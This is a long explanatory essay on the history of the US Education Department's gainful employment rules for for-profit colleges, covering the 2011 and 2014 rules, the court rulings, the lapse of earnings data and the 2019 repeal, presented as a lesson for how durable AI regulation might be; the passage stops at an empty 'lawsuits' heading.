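# The gainful employment rules for for-profit colleges, and what their reversals suggest for lasting AI rules

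## For-profit colleges, federal student aid, and how federal rules are made and undone

A for-profit college, which federal officials call a "proprietary institution", is a college that investors or proprietors own and run to make money. Since 2011 the US Department of Education has used its gainful employment (GE) rules to try to tie federal student aid at these colleges, and at career programs elsewhere, to whether the training pays off for students. The Department issued the first rule in 2011, and a federal court threw out most of it in 2012. The Obama administration issued a second in 2014, the Trump administration repealed it in 2019, and the Biden administration issued a third in 2023. In 2025 a Republican Congress put its own earnings test into law, and in July 2026 the Department rewrote its rule to match. This history bears on artificial intelligence because the federal AI rules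 of 2023 and 2024 also faced a change of president in 2025.

### Who pays a for-profit college

Title IV of the Higher Education Act of 1965 authorizes federal student aid, chiefly Pell Grants, which students do not repay, and Direct Loans, which they must repay. When someone enrolls in a medical assistant program, for example, the government makes the grant and the loan to the student, and the college takes its tuition out of them. If the program turns out to be worthless, the college generally keeps the tuition and the student still owes the loan.

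For-profit colleges were receiving large sums of federal student aid by the time the Department began writing GE rules. They enrolled 4.0 million students in 2010–11, up from 2.2 million four years earlier, and accounted for 13.5% of everyone at colleges that took Title IV aid. These figures are from *Department of Education Final Rules for Postsecondary Education Programs*, a 2013 report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. According to the same report, many for-profit colleges drew most of their income from Title IV. Congress caps that share at 90% of revenue.

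Participation in Title IV is voluntary, but a college that takes part needs a state's authorization, the approval of an accreditor that the Department recognizes, and the Department's own certification. Its individual programs have to qualify too. A college that depends on Title IV money is unlikely to survive losing that status. In December 2000 the Department ordered a chain called Computer Learning Centers to return $187 million, all the aid it had received since 1994, for allegedly paying recruiters by commission. The chain declared bankruptcy barely a month later. According to The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank and a critic of the sector, the chain closed 25 schools in 11 states, stranded at least 3,800 students and left the government to absorb their discharged debts.

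Federal student aid gives the government very strong but rather clumsy power over colleges. Cutting off a whole college also punishes students in its good programs. The gainful employment (GE) rules are narrower because they let the government judge one program at a time.

### What prompted the rules

A college paid by enrollment has a reason to sign up anyone who qualifies for aid. In the 1980s the results were bad enough that William Bennett, President Reagan's education secretary, called them "an outrage". Congress responded in 1992 by banning commissions for recruiters and cutting off aid to schools where too many former students defaulted on their loans. Between 1991 and 2000, 1,028 schools lost Title IV eligibility, and The Century Foundation counts more than 80% of them as for-profit. The foundation concedes that default rates are a crude measure, but they were not the only evidence.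 In the 1990s the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the for-profit schools most dependent on Title IV had lower completion and job placement rates and higher default rates.

For-profit chains then listed on the stock market, and investors wanted growth every quarter. The University of Phoenix had fewer than 27,000 students in 1994 and more than 225,000 ten years later. One way to grow was to recruit very poor students, who qualified for the largest Pell Grants, whether or not they were ready for college work. Some schools also exaggerated how well their graduates did. For example, students and the Illinois attorney general successfully sued Computer Learning Centers for inflating job placement rates and earnings.

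By 2010, when the Department started work on the first GE rule, concern had widened from defaults to include debt and low pay. Default rates don't count graduates who keep up their loan payments but are still worse off for having enrolled.

Many former students disagree. When the Department proposed its 2026 rule, thousands of people wrote to object, many of them cosmetologists, massage therapists and school owners. Many described careers they could not have started without federal aid. Dozens of others wrote in support of the rule and described debt, poor teaching and misleading promises about jobs. Both groups are probably right about their own schools, so a rule needs some measure to tell the programs apart, and the fights have mostly been about that measure.

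### Nine words that Congress left undefined

The Department could base its rules on an existing legal condition, so it did not have to ask Congress for a new power. Under the U.S. Code, a for-profit college qualifies for Title IV aid by offering training to "prepare students for gainful employment in a recognized occupation". PNPI's *Gainful Employment*, a briefing from a higher education policy institute, traces the condition to 1972, when Congress first opened the Higher Education Act's aid to for-profit colleges, while the Congressional Research Service dates it to the original act of 1965.

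The phrase covers nearly every program at a for-profit college and non-degree programs at any college. Degree programs at public and nonprofit colleges fall outside it. A community college's nursing certificate is therefore a GE program, but its associate degree in nursing is not. The same degree at a for-profit college is a GE program. The one exception at for-profit colleges is for liberal arts bachelor's programs that the college has offered since January 2009 under long-standing regional accreditation.

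Congress never defined "gainful employment", and for decades the Department of Education did not either. The loosest reading is that any paid work is gainful. The Department of Education (2026) rejects that reading because only training for hobbies or volunteering would then fail, and it reads "gainful" as "profitable" instead. In 2012 a federal judge thought the issue was "how much preparation is enough", which requires someone to choose a threshold. The Department's 2014 rule compared graduates' loan payments with their earnings, while its 2026 rule tested whether graduates earn more than people who never enrolled.

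Because the law did not define "gainful employment," one education secretary could create a test without a vote in Congress, and the next could remove it the same way. This made the rules easier for officials to write but less likely to last.

### How hard each kind of rule is to undo

How long a rule lasts depends largely on its legal form. An executive order, a written directive from the president to the executive branch, is the easiest to undo. The next president can revoke it immediately, as the Congressional Research Service explained in a 2016 analysis. Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama each reversed their predecessor on the same labor order, in February 1993, February 2001 and January 2009.

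Guidance is nearly as easy to undo. It includes the letters, bulletins and policy statements in which an agency explains how it reads the law, and it lacks the force of law. A new president can tell agency heads to withdraw it immediately, according to the same analysis, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*.

A regulation has the force of law, and it takes far longer to make. Most agencies draft a proposal in-house and then ask for comments. For Title IV, Congress requires the Department to bargain first, in a procedure called negotiated rulemaking. The Department announces its plans, holds a public hearing and picks negotiators from public nominations, usually 12 to 15 people who represent students, colleges, lenders, state agencies and others. They typically meet for three sessions about a month apart. The Department of Education's *Frequently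 Asked Questions* defines consensus as no dissent by any member, and members who are silent or absent count as not dissenting. If the committee reaches consensus, the Department must propose the agreed text except in limited circumstances, and the negotiators may not criticize it in public comments afterwards. If even one member dissents, the Department may write the proposal itself.

So any negotiator can block consensus, but doing so achieves little, because the Department is then free to write the rule as it chooses. Brookings' *Federal student lending rules* describes a negotiation in which one representative of for-profit schools blocked consensus on a number of issues.

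After the negotiation, the White House's regulatory office reviews the draft, and the Department publishes it as a proposed rule and accepts public comments for at least 30 days. The Department must answer the significant comments when it issues the final rule, which can be a lot of work. It received more than 90,000 comments on its 2010 proposals and 9,994 on the 2026 one. By its own estimate, the Department needed at least 149 days to complete the 2026 rule from start to finish.

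Even then, the "master calendar" in the U.S. Code determines when a student aid rule can take effect. Federal aid runs on award years that begin on July 1, and a Title IV rule must be published by November 1 to take effect the following July. A rule published after that date is delayed another full year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Rulemaking Process for the Higher Education Act's Title IV Regulations* (2025) gives the example of a rule published on December 1, 2025, which could not take effect until July 1, 2027. A new administration that takes office in January and wants a student aid rule in effect by the middle of its second year therefore has a little over nine months to complete the rulemaking.

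Congress can override the calendar. The Department argues that Congress did so by implication in the 2025 budget law, which set deadlines that no rulemaking could have met because only 120 days separated the law's signing from November 1. The Secretary can also let colleges choose to adopt a late rule early. This is much more useful for loosening rules than for tightening them, since few colleges volunteer for a new burden. In July 2026 the Department offered early adoption of its cuts to reporting requirements, and said it would treat any college that stopped reporting the dropped items as having accepted.

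### Repeal, delay and the courts

Rescission is the formal repeal of a regulation by the agency that issued it. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021), a report for Congress, explains that rescinding a rule takes the same steps as making one. A new president who dislikes a GE rule therefore cannot cancel it directly. The Education Department must again convene negotiators, publish a proposal, take comments, issue a final rule and follow the master calendar.

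Opponents can then sue. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. Judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a reasoned explanation connecting it to the decision. They apply the same scrutiny to a repeal as to a new rule. An agency that changes course must acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it, address earlier factual findings that contradict its position, and consider people who relied on the old policy. It must believe the new policy is better, but it does not have to prove it. An administration with different priorities can therefore defend a reversal in court if it meets these requirements. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that judges should stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, which makes a rule that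 rests on an undefined phrase more vulnerable to legal challenge than most.

Agencies may be tempted to delay a rule instead of going through the process of repealing it. Courts have mostly rejected this shortcut in principle. In a 2017 case over methane leaks, a federal appeals court held that a 90-day suspension of an environmental rule amounted to amending or revoking it, and so was subject to review. But a delay can take effect long before a court rules on it. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes an example. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency postponed compliance deadlines for iron and steel plants without first taking comments, under a "good cause" exception that courts have treated as meant for emergencies. Environmental groups sued. The agency issued a final version in December after taking comments, and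 in July 2026 the court dismissed the challenge to the original delay as moot, without deciding whether the agency had been entitled to skip the comments. The Higher Education Act also has a good cause exception, so student aid rules could be delayed the same way.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to cancel a new rule. Within 60 legislative days, it can pass a resolution that needs only a simple majority in the Senate and the president's signature. When a rule arrives late in one session, the clock restarts in the next, often under a new president. After a cancellation, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress authorizes it. The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) notes that most cancellations have come just after the White House changed parties. GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional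 Review Act* list every rule canceled up to April 2026, including two Education Department rules in March 2017, but no GE rule. The 2014 rule was more than two years old when Trump took office, well outside the window.

A statute is the hardest kind of federal rule to undo. A president cannot repeal one alone, and an ordinary repeal bill needs 60 votes in the Senate if opponents filibuster.

### What it means for a rule to last

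A rule can be durable in three senses: its text stays in force, officials apply it, or its effects persist. One can hold without the others more often than one might expect, and the older protections against for-profit colleges include an example of each.

In 1992 Congress created state review boards to investigate colleges that showed signs of trouble. It withdrew the boards' funding in March 1995 but didn't repeal the law behind them until 1998, so for three years the law was in force but nobody applied it. Officials kept applying the cutoff for high default rates, but in 1998 Congress extended the time borrowers could go without paying before they counted as in default, from 180 days to 270. The share of borrowers postponing payments through deferment or forbearance also doubled between 1996 and 1999. Reported default rates fell, and by 2001 the cutoff caught hardly any colleges.

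A rule's effects can also outlast the rule. When the Department loosened the ban on recruiter commissions in October 2002, under new leadership friendlier to the industry, Computer Learning Centers had already been closed for well over a year.

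## Writing the rule, 2009 to January 2017

The Obama administration spent almost all of its eight years writing a gainful employment rule, losing it in court, writing another and publishing the first scores. It announced the project in May 2009, four months after taking office, and released the scores in January 2017, eleven days before leaving.

### The 2011 rule and the campaign against it

The Department held three public hearings in 2009 and then convened negotiators, as Title IV requires. The negotiators failed to agree, so the Department wrote its own proposals and published them in June and July 2010. The June proposal dealt mainly with what colleges would have to report to the government and tell applicants. The July proposal contained the tests that could end a program's aid.

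Two of the tests were debt-to-earnings rates. One divided a typical graduate's yearly loan payment by yearly earnings, and the other divided it by "discretionary" earnings, the part above 150% of the poverty line. The third test, the repayment rate, measured the share of federal loans to former students, both graduates and dropouts, whose balances were shrinking. During the negotiations officials had suggested requiring a repayment rate of 75% for all borrowers, and later 90% for those who finished. By July 2010 they had lowered the threshold for fully passing to 45%, and programs below 35% would risk losing aid if they also failed the debt tests.

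For-profit colleges fought the proposal hard. PBS's *How the For-Profit College Industry Took on the Obama Administration (and Won)* (2011), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, puts their spending on lobbyists and strategists at more than $16 million. They hired Democrats with close ties to the White House, including Anita Dunn, its former communications director, and Dick Gephardt, a former House majority leader. The campaign led to more than two dozen meetings with White House and Education Department officials and helped produce the 90,000 public comments, about three quarters of them hostile. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House passed a spending bill that would have barred the Department from using the bill's funds on any gainful employment rule, but the Senate did not act on it.

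The final tests, which the Department published in June 2011, were much milder. They had a single set of limits, and a program needed to meet only one: a repayment rate of at least 35%, loan payments of no more than 12% of earnings, or loan payments of no more than 30% of discretionary earnings. A program would lose aid only if it missed all three in three out of four years. PBS reports that the share of schools facing penalties fell from 16% under the original proposal to at most 5%, with no penalties before 2015.

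People involved disagreed about whether the lobbying did this. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory office, said that "the haranguing had zero effect" and that the industry had simply made some reasonable arguments. Robert Shireman, a former Education Department official, said the industry had "decided to raise holy hell". Both accounts could be true, since the campaign also put the industry's arguments in front of the officials writing the rule.

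### Why a judge struck it down

The Association of Private Sector Colleges and Universities, the for-profit colleges' trade group, sued anyway. On June 30, 2012, the day before the tests were due to take effect, Judge Rudolph Contreras threw them out in *Association of Private Sector Colleges and Universities v. Duncan* (2012). President Obama had recently appointed Contreras (Adams, 2012, *Court Ruling Puts New Gainful-Employment Regulation on Hold*), so the judge was not an obvious opponent of the policy.

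Contreras agreed that the Department had the power to write such a rule. The association argued that "gainful employment" plainly means any job that pays, but he found the phrase ambiguous and the Department's reading reasonable. The association also called the rule an "elephant in a mousehole", lawyers' shorthand for a huge policy that an agency claims to find in a minor clause. Contreras answered that the Department had "gone looking for rats in ratholes", as the law allowed.

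Contreras also excused an error in the Department's evidence. The association said the tests measured which students a college enrolled, not how well it taught them. The Department had answered with an analysis in which the share of minority students explained 1% of the variation in repayment rates, but the correct figure was 20%. Contreras let this pass because the Department had found that the share of students with Pell Grants explained 23% and had called that relationship "modest", so it would presumably have said the same of 20%.

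Contreras rejected the 35% repayment threshold. The Department had sources for its other limits. Lenders commonly used 8% of income as a ceiling for manageable debt, and the economists Sandy Baum and Saul Schwartz had recommended 20% of discretionary income as the outer limit for student loans. The Department raised both numbers by half, to 12% and 30%, to leave a margin for graduates who worked part-time or had left the workforce. For the repayment rate, it had no study or industry standard. It chose 35% because about a quarter of programs fell below that line, which it considered enough to be meaningful but not too many. Contreras wrote that the Department had "picked a palatable figure" and pointed out that the same reasoning would have justified failing the bottom tenth or the bottom half.

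Contreras struck down nearly all of the rules because of one bad number in the repayment test. The Department had said repeatedly that the three tests worked together, so he refused to remove only one. That makes sense because a program could pass on any single test, so removing the repayment test alone would have left colleges with a harsher rule than the Department had adopted. He struck down the reporting requirements because federal law bars the Department from building a database of identifiable students unless the aid programs need one, and without the tests it could not show a need. He also struck down a rule that gave the Department a say over new programs. Only the disclosures survived, so colleges still had to tell applicants about costs, typical debt, on-time graduation and job placement. The Department asked the court to restore the reporting requirements, and in 2013 the court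 refused.

The Department lost in court because of flaws in how it had made the rule, and it could more or less tell from the ruling how to fix them. The 2011 tests were due to apply from July 2012, but their replacements did not take effect until July 2015.

### The 2014 rule

The Department proposed a new rule in March 2014, received about 95,000 comments and published the final version, *Program Integrity* (2014), on October 31, one day before the master calendar's deadline.

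The new rule had no repayment test. The March proposal had also included a loan default rate for each program, which would also have counted dropouts, but the Department removed it after the comments came in. Only graduates now affected a program's score. Kelchen, a higher education researcher, considers this one of the rule's main weaknesses in the commentary *Highlights from the gainful employment data release* (2017), because a program can look good even if it is so poor that many students leave before finishing.

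What remained was the debt-to-earnings formula, which works as follows:

1. The Department takes the program's graduates from a two-year period and finds their median debt for the program. It includes federal loans, private loans and money they owe the college itself.
2. It converts the median debt into a yearly loan payment. For certificates and associate degrees it assumes repayment over ten years, a period that the U.S. Department of Education (2018), under new leadership, would call too short.
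3. It obtains the graduates' mean and median yearly earnings from the Social Security Administration, at least two years after they left, and uses whichever is higher.
4. It divides the payment by those earnings, which gives the first rate. Then it subtracts 150% of the poverty line from the earnings and divides the payment by what is left, which gives the second.

A program passes if the payment is at most 8% of earnings or at most 20% of discretionary earnings. It fails if the payment exceeds both 12% of earnings and 30% of discretionary earnings. Any other program is "in the zone", which is a kind of formal warning.

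Two invented programs illustrate this. Both examples use the 2014 poverty line for a person living alone, $11,670. Only earnings above one and a half times that amount, $17,505, are discretionary.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings | $22,000 | $40,000 |
| Discretionary earnings | $4,495 | $22,495 |
| Yearly loan payment | $1,500 | $7,000 |
| Payment as a share of earnings | 6.8% | 17.5% |
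| Payment as a share of discretionary earnings | 33.4% | 31.1% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Program A's graduates are poorly paid, and their loan payments take up a third of their discretionary earnings. The program still passes, because the payments are 6.8% of total earnings, under the 8% limit. Program B's graduates earn almost twice as much, but their debt is far larger, and the program fails on both rates. Cutting the yearly payment by about $250 would move it into the zone. To pass, it would have to cut the payment by more than a third, to about $4,500.

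With this poverty line, both rates allow the same payment when graduates earn $29,175. Below that, the limit on the share of total earnings is easier to meet, and above it, the limit on the share of discretionary earnings is easier. Without the total-earnings limit, any program whose graduates earned less than $17,505 would fail however little they owed. Under that limit, a program whose graduates earn $15,000 a year can pass if their annual payment is no more than $1,200. The formula therefore fails programs whose graduates owe too much for what they earn, but it does not fail programs for low pay alone or measure whether the training raised anyone's earnings.

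A program lost its federal aid if it failed in two out of three consecutive years, or if it spent four consecutive years failing or in the zone. It then stayed ineligible for three years. When a program was one bad year away from losing aid, the college had to warn current and prospective students. During a transition lasting the first seven years, the Department would recalculate the rates using the debt of more recent students, so that a college could save a program by lowering its prices. Otherwise the lower prices would have taken years to affect the rates, because the earnings data described people who had graduated several years earlier.

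The 2014 rule was tougher than the one the industry had defeated. The 12% and 30% limits, which had been the threshold for passing in 2011, became the threshold for failing. Programs could no longer pass through the repayment test instead, and two failing years, rather than three, were enough to disqualify them. The Department's *Fact Sheet on Final Gainful Employment Regulations* (2014) forecast that about 1,400 programs would not pass. They enrolled about 840,000 students, 99% of them at for-profit colleges.

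### The rule survives in court

Trade groups sued in New York and Washington and lost both cases. Judge Lewis Kaplan upheld the rule in May 2015 in the New York case, *Association of Proprietary Colleges v. Duncan*. Judge John Bates upheld it a month later in the Washington case, *Association of Private Sector Colleges & Universities v. Duncan*.

The plaintiffs again argued that a gainful job is any job that pays. Bates found that dictionaries supported both sides, since "gainful" can mean either "providing an income" or "profitable". He added that if "employment" already means paid work, the association's reading turns the phrase into "a paying job that pays". Even if everyone agreed on what a gainful job was, Congress had not said how to judge whether a program prepares students for one, so the Department had to devise a test.

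In March 2016 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, agreed in a short judgment that it chose not to publish as a precedent. *Association of Private Sector Colleges and Universities v. Duncan* (2016) contains probably the best argument for the Department's reading. Much of the aid comes as loans, and the judges thought it "would be strange for Congress to loan out money" for training that led to jobs that paid too little for students to repay it. They reasoned that Congress would have given grants if it had not cared about repayment. The argument is weaker for Pell Grants, which students do not repay but which a failing program would also lose.

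The reporting requirement also survived this time. The Department had limited it to students who received federal aid and put the information into an existing loan database.

These rulings all applied *Chevron*, the 1984 precedent for deferring to agencies, which the Supreme Court later abandoned in *Loper Bright*. Under that precedent, the courts decided only that the Department was allowed to read "gainful employment" this way, not that it had to, so a later education secretary could argue for another reasonable reading.

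### The first scores

The Department published the first scores on January 9, 2017. According to its press release, *Education Department Releases Final Debt-to-Earnings Rates for Gainful Employment Programs*, most of them covered students who had graduated between July 2010 and June 2012, before the rule existed. Kelchen counts 8,637 programs at 2,616 colleges. Of those programs, 803 (9.3%) failed and 1,239 (14.4%) were in the zone. The total of 2,042 that did not pass was higher than the forecast of about 1,400, even though some weak programs had closed or become cheaper in the meantime.

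About 98% of the failing programs were at for-profit colleges, but failure rates varied within the sector. At for-profit colleges whose longest courses took less than two years, 4.4% of programs failed, compared with 22.5% at four-year for-profit colleges. DeVry, Kaplan, Strayer and Phoenix, some of the most famous chains, had 16 failing programs between them, while Vaterott, Sanford-Brown, Virginia College and the Art Institute of Phoenix had at least 19 each. The prestigious nonprofits Harvard, Johns Hopkins and the University of Southern California each had one failing program. Harvard suspended admissions to its program, a graduate course in theater, within a week.

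No program at a public college failed. Kelchen attributes this to state and local subsidies, which keep tuition low. Kaplan's ruling includes figures consistent with this, which show that about 13% of community college students borrowed, compared with as many as 96% at for-profit colleges. But most public and nonprofit programs had no score, because the Department did not rate programs with fewer than 30 graduates in the period. It rated 58% of eligible programs at for-profit colleges but only 16% at public and nonprofit colleges.

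Steve Gunderson, who led the largest for-profit trade group, accused the Department of publishing a list of failures before the appeals process had finished, Inside Higher Ed reported. Colleges had 14 days to give notice of an appeal and 60 days to file one. More than 200 colleges gave notice for 536 programs, according to *200 Colleges to Appeal Gainful Employment Ratings* (2017), a news item from AACRAO, the college registrars' association. But colleges gave notice in time for only 289 of the 803 failing programs, according to Career Education Review's *New Gainful Employment Guidance Falls Well Short of Expectations*.

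Later documents give a smaller number of failures. The U.S. Department of Education's *Program Integrity* (2019), the rule that repealed the 2014 one, has 743 failing programs out of the same 8,637, or 8.6%. The 60 missing programs were all at for-profit colleges. Kelchen's percentages work out to 16 failures at nonprofit colleges, the same as in the 2019 rule, but the for-profit count drops from 787 to 727.

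The most likely explanation for the difference between the two counts is in a footnote to the Department of Education's 2018 proposal to repeal the rule. The 8,637 programs include some that had preliminary rates but no official pass, zone or fail, because their accreditation or eligibility changed while the Department was checking the data. If 60 of these had rates above both limits, that would explain why 803 programs had failing rates but 743 officially failed. Appeals are another possible explanation. Kelchen noted that 67 failing programs, all at for-profit colleges, were still contesting their classification when the scores came out. On either count, for-profit colleges ran about 98% of the failing programs.

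None of the failing programs lost aid that January, because the rule required a second failure within three years. Baker (2017) reminded colleges in *Gainful Employment Electronic Announcement #104* that appeals were due by March 10. By then Donald Trump had been president for seven weeks, and his administration was responsible for ruling on the appeals and calculating the next year's scores.

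## Delay and repeal, 2017 to 2020

The 2014 rule formally remained in effect until July 2020, but it had stopped working long before then. The Trump administration postponed several of the rule's deadlines, and in May 2018 the Education Department lost access to the earnings data it needed to score programs.

### The delays

Colleges faced two deadlines when the new administration took office. A college that disputed the earnings behind a bad score had until March 10, 2017, to appeal. By April 3, every college with GE programs had to start using a new disclosure template, a standard form listing facts such as a program's length, cost and typical debt. The college had to post the form on the program's web page, include it in promotional materials and give it directly to prospective students.

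On March 6 the Department moved both deadlines to July 1. Mahaffie, the acting assistant secretary, wrote in *Gainful Employment Electronic Announcement #105* (2017) that this would give the Department time to review the rule. At the end of June the Department let the web page requirement go ahead but postponed the other disclosures for a year. In June 2018 it postponed them for another year, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Department of Education Further Postpones Certain Gainful Employment Disclosure Requirements* (2018).

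| What colleges had to do | Original deadline | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Submit earnings appeals | March 10, 2017 | February 1, 2018 |
| Post disclosures on program web pages | April 3, 2017 | July 1, 2017 |
| Put disclosures in promotional materials and give them to prospective students | April 3, 2017 | July 1, 2019, the day colleges could start ignoring the rule |

The longer delay to appeals was partly due to a court ruling. The American Association of Cosmetology Schools sued over the appeals process and won on June 28, 2017. A college could appeal by surveying its graduates about their earnings, but only if at least half of them responded, and the judge had doubts about that requirement. The order covered only the association's members, but the U.S. Department of Education applied it to every college. In August, the department dropped the 50% requirement and set new deadlines.

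The Department also let colleges give notice of an appeal until October, although the original period had closed in January. This gave a second chance to appeal to the owners of the 514 failing programs that had missed the first deadline. A college that planned to appeal no longer had to warn students about a bad score while the appeal was pending.

The Department made these delays without first proposing them and taking comments. It made the first through an announcement on its website and the later ones through notices in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Courts have mostly rejected this kind of shortcut in principle.

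### How the rule lost its data

The Department of Education doesn't hold records of what graduates earn, so it relied on the Social Security Administration. Under the Department's *Amended Information Exchange Agreement*, it sent Social Security names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, grouped by program. Social Security sent back the mean and median earnings for each group, with nothing that could identify a person. The agreement ran for five years from May 24, 2013.

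In March 2018 the Department began preparing a second set of scores. Its agreement with Social Security expired on May 24, before the Department had obtained the earnings data, and Social Security did not renew it.

Social Security declined to explain why, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Agencies at Loggerheads Over Gainful-Employment Data*. The Department and Democrats in Congress both thought part of the reason was a dispute over another program, which forgives the loans of students whose colleges defrauded them. The Department had used the earnings data to give some of these borrowers only partial relief, and in May 2018 a federal court ruled that using the data this way violated privacy law.

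Department officials said they had no choice. Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, blamed the Department's own delays and its misuse of the data. Jordan Matsudaira, an economist who had worked in the Obama White House, said it "strains credulity a little bit" that the Department couldn't get the data back if it wanted to. Social Security had a plausible reason to be wary after the privacy ruling, but the Department had given it that reason. The second set of scores was already late when the agreement expired.

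The lapse disabled the 2014 rule because its text required the U.S. Department of Education to use Social Security data. The Internal Revenue Service and the Census Bureau had earnings data too, but the Department concluded that switching to either would require another negotiated rulemaking. Without earnings data, it could not calculate new debt-to-earnings rates. A program lost aid only after repeated bad scores, so programs that had failed once could keep their aid. The Department also argued in court that the outcome of the earnings appeals no longer mattered.

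Colleges still had to send the Department data about their graduates, but the Department could not use that data to score them. In May 2019 the National Student Legal Defense Network's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2019) asked for any earnings data that Social Security had supplied since January 2017. The group pointed out that the rule "remains the law of the land".

The 2014 rule had survived two lawsuits, but its penalties depended on an agreement between two agencies that either could end with 90 days' notice. Letting the agreement expire didn't require a proposal, public comments or a reasoned explanation. A sentence in the rule allowing the Department to use another federal data source would have avoided this problem.

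### The formal repeal

Rescinding the rule took much longer. The Department announced in June 2017 that it would reopen the subject, and the negotiators it convened that December met for 12 days without reaching consensus. Most higher education analysts expected Betsy DeVos, the education secretary, to scale the rule back, according to Brookings, but in August 2018 she proposed to abolish it.

The Department received comments from 13,921 people and organizations, and it missed the master calendar's deadline of November 1, 2018. Missing the deadline delayed the repeal by a year, to July 2020, and the head of the for-profit colleges' lobby group angrily criticized the delay. The Department published the final repeal on July 1, 2019. If it had also missed the November 2019 deadline, the repeal could not have taken effect on the normal schedule until July 2021, when Joe Biden was president.

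The Department of Education used its power to let colleges adopt a rule early, so they didn't have to wait until 2020 for the repeal to apply. Under its *Gainful Employment Electronic Announcement #122* (2019), a college could drop the 2014 rule on July 1, 2019, by recording the decision in its own files. It could then remove the disclosures from its website and skip the data report due in October. *Gainful employment whiplash* (2019), a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, recounts that the Department had spent the previous few weeks urging colleges to prepare for the disclosures, which it had postponed three times. The Department announced the repeal on Friday, June 28, and the disclosures were due the following Monday.

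The master calendar is meant to give colleges and students time to prepare for a change. It kept the 2014 rule in force for an extra year, but only for colleges that chose to keep following it.

### The Department's reasons and the replies

The Department's strongest argument was that the formula rewarded public subsidies more than good training. In Colorado, a community college's massage therapy program passed with average graduate earnings of $9,516 a year, while a for-profit one failed with $15,929. In Ohio, a community college's medical assistant program passed with median earnings of $14,742, while a for-profit one failed with $21,737. State and local taxpayers had paid part of the cost at the community colleges, so students there borrowed less.

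The rule was meant to identify programs that left students with too much debt for their earnings. Since the Colorado for-profit program failed, its typical graduate must have owed loan payments of more than about $1,900 a year, or 12% of earnings of $15,929. That is a heavy burden for someone earning so little, whoever paid for the community college. Some commenters pointed out that any college could pass by cutting its tuition. The examples do show that the 2014 rule left very low-paying programs alone if they were cheap enough, but this seems a better argument for adding an earnings test than for dropping the debt test.

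The Department also said that the formula exaggerated what graduates had to pay, because many borrowers could choose plans with lower payments. This is true, but lower payments can leave a borrower owing more each year. In the same document, the Department counted loans whose balances were growing under these plans as "in distress", along with loans in default or more than 30 days overdue. By that measure, 43% of outstanding loans were in distress.

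Another objection was that the 8% and 20% thresholds had no empirical basis. They were somewhat arbitrary, since a graduate who spends 9% of earnings on loan payments is not much worse off than one who spends 8%. But even the judge who struck down the 2011 rule had accepted that the Department had sources for these numbers. No court ruled on whether the Department had adequately explained why it stopped relying on them.

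The argument about student background had more research behind it. For-profit colleges enroll more students who would have trouble repaying loans wherever they studied. The Department cited a 2016 Brookings paper that found 33% of for-profit students were single parents (18% at community colleges) and 80% were financially independent (59% at community colleges). It also cited a 2014 study of loan defaults by Lochner and Monge-Naranjo and concluded that defaults depended largely on who the borrowers were.

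Much of this evidence, however, was about defaults, which the 2014 rule did not use to decide whether a program kept its aid. Opponents of the repeal cited a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis in which attending a four-year for-profit college was the strongest predictor of default, stronger even than dropping out. Brookings noted that Senator Ted Kennedy had made DeVos's argument in 1987, when he opposed Bennett's plan to act against schools with high default rates. Kennedy changed his mind as evidence of abuses accumulated and voted for the 1992 law that cut those schools off. Student background probably explains part of the gap between the sectors, but neither side's evidence shows how much.

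DeVos also thought it unfair to single out one kind of college. Under the 2014 rule, a bad degree program at a nonprofit college faced no test, and students comparing it with a for-profit program had no score for it. Senator Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican, agreed that "the same rules ought to be applied to all institutions". As education secretary in 1991, he had wanted states to set minimum standards for completion and job placement at vocational programs only. Brookings replied that the sectors already operate under different laws. For example, a for-profit college can pay its surplus to its owners, while a nonprofit must spend it on its mission. Congress also chose to apply the gainful employment condition to only some programs.

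The Department said it had wanted to write a similar standard for every college but lacked the power, because the words "gainful employment" cover only certain programs. That explains why it could not extend the rule, as Congress later let it do for the 2026 version, but not why it had to drop the rule for the programs it did cover. The Department also argued that the repayment problem was too large for a narrow rule. When it corrected a coding error in January 2017, its figure for the share of borrowers who had paid down any of their loan balance within three years fell from 61% to 41%. But the size of the problem is a weak reason to drop a rule that addressed part of it.

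The delays had also made the rule harder to defend. Some commenters feared that it would reduce access to career training, and the Department said it shared that concern. It wrote that the long-term effects were "impossible to know for certain" because no program had yet lost its aid. By then, the Department had postponed deadlines three times and had not produced a second set of scores.

### What the repeal cost and what replaced it

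The main cost of the repeal that the Department identified was that some programs that would have lost aid under the 2014 rule would keep it. If those programs were of poor quality, the government would keep paying for them and students would keep borrowing. The teachers' unions that later sued cited estimates that this would cost taxpayers $5.3 billion over ten years, Courthouse News reported. But the repeal also removed requirements that took an estimated 6.9 million hours of paperwork, according to GAO's *Department of Education* (2019).

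In place of the rule, the Department offered the College Scorecard, a federal website that already published data about each college. The Department planned to add data on individual programs, including size, students' typical debt and monthly payments, and loan repayment and default rates. Students could then compare programs and avoid the bad ones.

The Scorecard had some advantages over the 2014 rule. It would cover every program that took Title IV aid, including degrees at public and nonprofit colleges, and colleges would not publish figures about themselves. But the Scorecard carried no penalties. Brookings complained that, under DeVos's plan, every student in a career program could drop out deep in debt and the program would still get federal aid.

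The Department could change the Scorecard without writing a regulation, which made it easy to expand but just as easy for a later secretary to cut back. The Scorecard also shows that the government's problem with earnings data was mostly legal. The Department was promising to publish debt and earnings figures for all Title IV programs, while the 2014 rule stopped it from scoring career programs with any earnings data except Social Security's.

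### The lawsuits

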